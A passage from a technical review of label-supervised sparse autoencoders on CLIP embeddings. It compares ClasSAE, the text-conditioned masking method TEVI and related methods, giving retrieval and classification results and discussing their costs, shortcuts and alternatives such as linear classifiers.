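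Whether training for the task beats selecting features afterward depends on which SAEs are compared. ClasSAE L1 beat the standard SAE by 3.9 points, but the basic version of ClasSAE lost to it by 1.0. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch instead of per image, scored 0.2% even though it preserves 97% of the variance. Much of the information about the class is probably still there, but the scoring rule doesn't detect it. The table therefore compares how well each SAE suits this rule. Logistic regression on each SAE's features would be a fairer test of how much information about the class they contain.

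ClasSAE also does not produce short lists of features. With 40 classes for each of its 16,384 features, a class has about 655 features on average. Stępień and colleagues removed the top features for one class and measured whether a probe for that class suffered more than probes for other classes. With 20 features removed, ClasSAE Hard scored 0.06 and BatchTopK 0.45. With 600 removed, ClasSAE Hard scored 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the standard SAE and 0.05 for BatchTopK. So an ordinary SAE would be better for steering a handful of features, while ClasSAE is better for removing nearly everything specific to a class.

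Other methods use labels differently. To give the SAE a stable starting point, *AlignSAE* (2025) first trains it for 100 epochs on reconstruction alone. It then trains for 500 epochs with additional terms, one of which aligns features with labelled relations. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the concepts in advance and trains only a decoder. It applies this to the text embeddings of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to edit prompts one concept at a time.

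### TEVI: a mask that depends on the text

One weight vector for all images and classes cannot strengthen the wheel feature for tractors while weakening it for lamps. TEVI, the main method of Mahajan and colleagues, calculates a new mask for every text. A small neural network $f$ reads the text embedding $t$ and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each SAE feature:

$$x_{|t} = b_{pre} + \sum_i m_i(t)\, c_i\, d_i, \qquad m(t) = \sigma(f(t))$$

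Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For "a photo of a tractor", the network might keep the wheel and cab features and suppress grass. CLIP then compares the text with this edited version of the image. The network makes a separate edit for each candidate text, such as "a photo of a lawn mower", so the method doesn't need to know the true class.

Training uses image-caption pairs instead of class labels. For image $n$ with caption $t_n$, half of the loss is

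$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(x_{n|t_n}, t_n)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(x_{n|t_j}, t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

and the other half compares one caption with many images in the same way. The wrong captions $t_j$ in the denominator also edit the image. Otherwise, the network could learn masks that make any image fit any caption. When Mahajan and colleagues left these edits out, CLIP chose the right caption first for only 5.5% of the images in DOCCI, a benchmark with long, detailed captions. Ordinary CLIP managed 20.4%.

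Mahajan and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million image-caption pairs. They then trained the SAE and the masking network, keeping the image encoder fixed but fine-tuning the text encoder. The table shows how often, in per cent, ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption first. MS COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, and DOCCI and IIW have long ones.

| Method | MS COCO | Flickr30k | DOCCI | IIW |
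|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.0 | 59.7 | 20.4 | 51.0 |
| Text encoder fine-tuned, no mask | 35.6 | 63.2 | 23.5 | 53.1 |
| Mask on CLIP's own dimensions, no SAE | 35.8 | 63.6 | 24.0 | 56.8 |
| TEVI | 35.5 | 64.5 | 24.1 | 55.8 |

TEVI improved on CLIP by 2.5 to 4.9 points. But fine-tuning the text encoder alone produced much of this gain, and a mask without an SAE did about as well. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that noisy captions and the SAE's imperfect separation of concepts may be the cause.

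The SAE does make the mask more selective. For 1,528 pairs of objects in DOCCI photographs, Mahajan and colleagues edited the image once for each object's name and checked whether each edited version was closer to its own object than to the other. TEVI succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the mask without an SAE and 50% for guessing. The mask retains few features, about 8 of the 128 active ones on MS COCO and 12 on IIW. Zeroing the 32 features with the highest mask values reduced the share of correct first choices on DOCCI from 24.2% to 8.6%, while zeroing the 32 with the lowest values reduced it only to 22.9%.

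This selectivity did not help much with classification. On five variants of ImageNet, TEVI changed zero-shot accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.1 points. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 28.1% to 30.7%, but both figures are far below those of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on many more images. Mahajan and colleagues recommend using the original embeddings for classification. They suggest that masks help less here because a class name mentions only one thing, while a caption mentions several. Another possible reason is that the network makes each mask from a single text. The mask for "tractor" is the same whether the alternative is a lawn mower or a pickup truck, so it can't focus on the features that separate the two classes being compared.

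### What the labels cost

PASS and ClasSAE need a label for every training image, while VS2 needs none. The features PASS and ClasSAE learn may also be less useful for other tasks. ClasSAE had no dead features, which Stępień and colleagues attribute to every feature serving a class. This uses the SAE's full capacity, but a feature for "clipart" or "evening light" doesn't help separate ImageNet's classes, so the loss favours replacing it with one that does. *Position* (2025) recommends in its full title that researchers use SAEs to discover unknowns, but an SAE that learns from a fixed list of classes is less suited to that.

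Adapting to one set of classes need not reduce accuracy on others. When Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with the SAE penalty, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 68.2% to 71.2%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 63.6%. Their SAE, however, was trained without labels and was used to limit the changes to CLIP. Nobody has reported a similar test on new classes for PASS or ClasSAE.

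An SAE trained on labels also learns any shortcuts in them. ClasSAE would assign the ploughed soil feature to tractors as readily as the wheel feature, because both are equally associated with the class. Or it might merge the two into one "tractor" feature, since the class loss doesn't reward keeping them apart. A reviewer could then no longer remove the soil and keep the wheel.

Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on the image patches of DINOv3, a vision model, giving every patch the label of the whole image, even if the patch showed only background. On a photograph of a Siamese cat and a terrier, the features assigned to each animal fired on that animal. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is only one photograph, and cats and terriers don't have a typical background the way tractors do.

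A feature that training has fitted to a class may also describe CLIP less faithfully. An ordinary SAE learns only from CLIP's activations, so a clean "tractor" feature is some evidence that CLIP represents tractors as a unit. In ClasSAE, training on labels might have led the encoder to create the same feature by combining several weak clues that CLIP never combines. The high agreement on held-out images shows only that the feature predicts the class. Testing whether CLIP uses the feature still requires calculating its push $g_i$ or ablating it.

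### Why not train an ordinary classifier?

Anyone with labels could train a classifier directly on CLIP's activations. For CIFAR-100 and a class token with 768 dimensions, a linear classifier has about 77,000 weights, while the SAE used in VS2 has 4.7 million. Neither Chatzoudis and colleagues nor Stępień and colleagues report the accuracy of such a classifier, so it isn't clear that PASS or ClasSAE would beat it. The ImageNet results suggest they might not. Ordinary fine-tuning brought ViT-B/16 to 81.3%, while the best version of ClasSAE reached 79.9% with the larger ViT-L/14. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning retrains the whole image encoder and ClasSAE leaves it fixed.

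Chatzoudis and colleagues argue that their method takes less compute to train. With stored activations, their SAE needs 14 million operations per image, compared with about 26 billion for full fine-tuning or LoRA. This is a good argument against fine-tuning, but a linear classifier on the same stored activations would need even less compute. They also stress that PASS needs no labels at test time, but neither does any trained classifier.

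Morelli and colleagues, who do train an ordinary classifier, give a different reason for including an SAE. It lets them control which features change and inspect the changes afterwards, as with the pirate ship. Their results support this, since accuracy is nearly the same as with a plain penalty but more of the original features remain.

Stępień and colleagues want an SAE for editing, with classification as a by-product. They argue that people who remove a concept or reduce a bias usually know the concept in advance, so the SAE might as well learn it from the start. In one test, they erased classes from the embeddings by weakening each feature according to its link with the class, then repeated this with the links shuffled among the same features. With ClasSAE Hard, accuracy on the erased classes fell 82 points further with the real links than with the shuffled ones, compared with 22 points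 for the standard SAE. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 1.1 and 5.5 points, respectively. Deleting a class from an ordinary classifier is easier, but it leaves the information in the embedding, where it remains available to any other system that uses the embedding.
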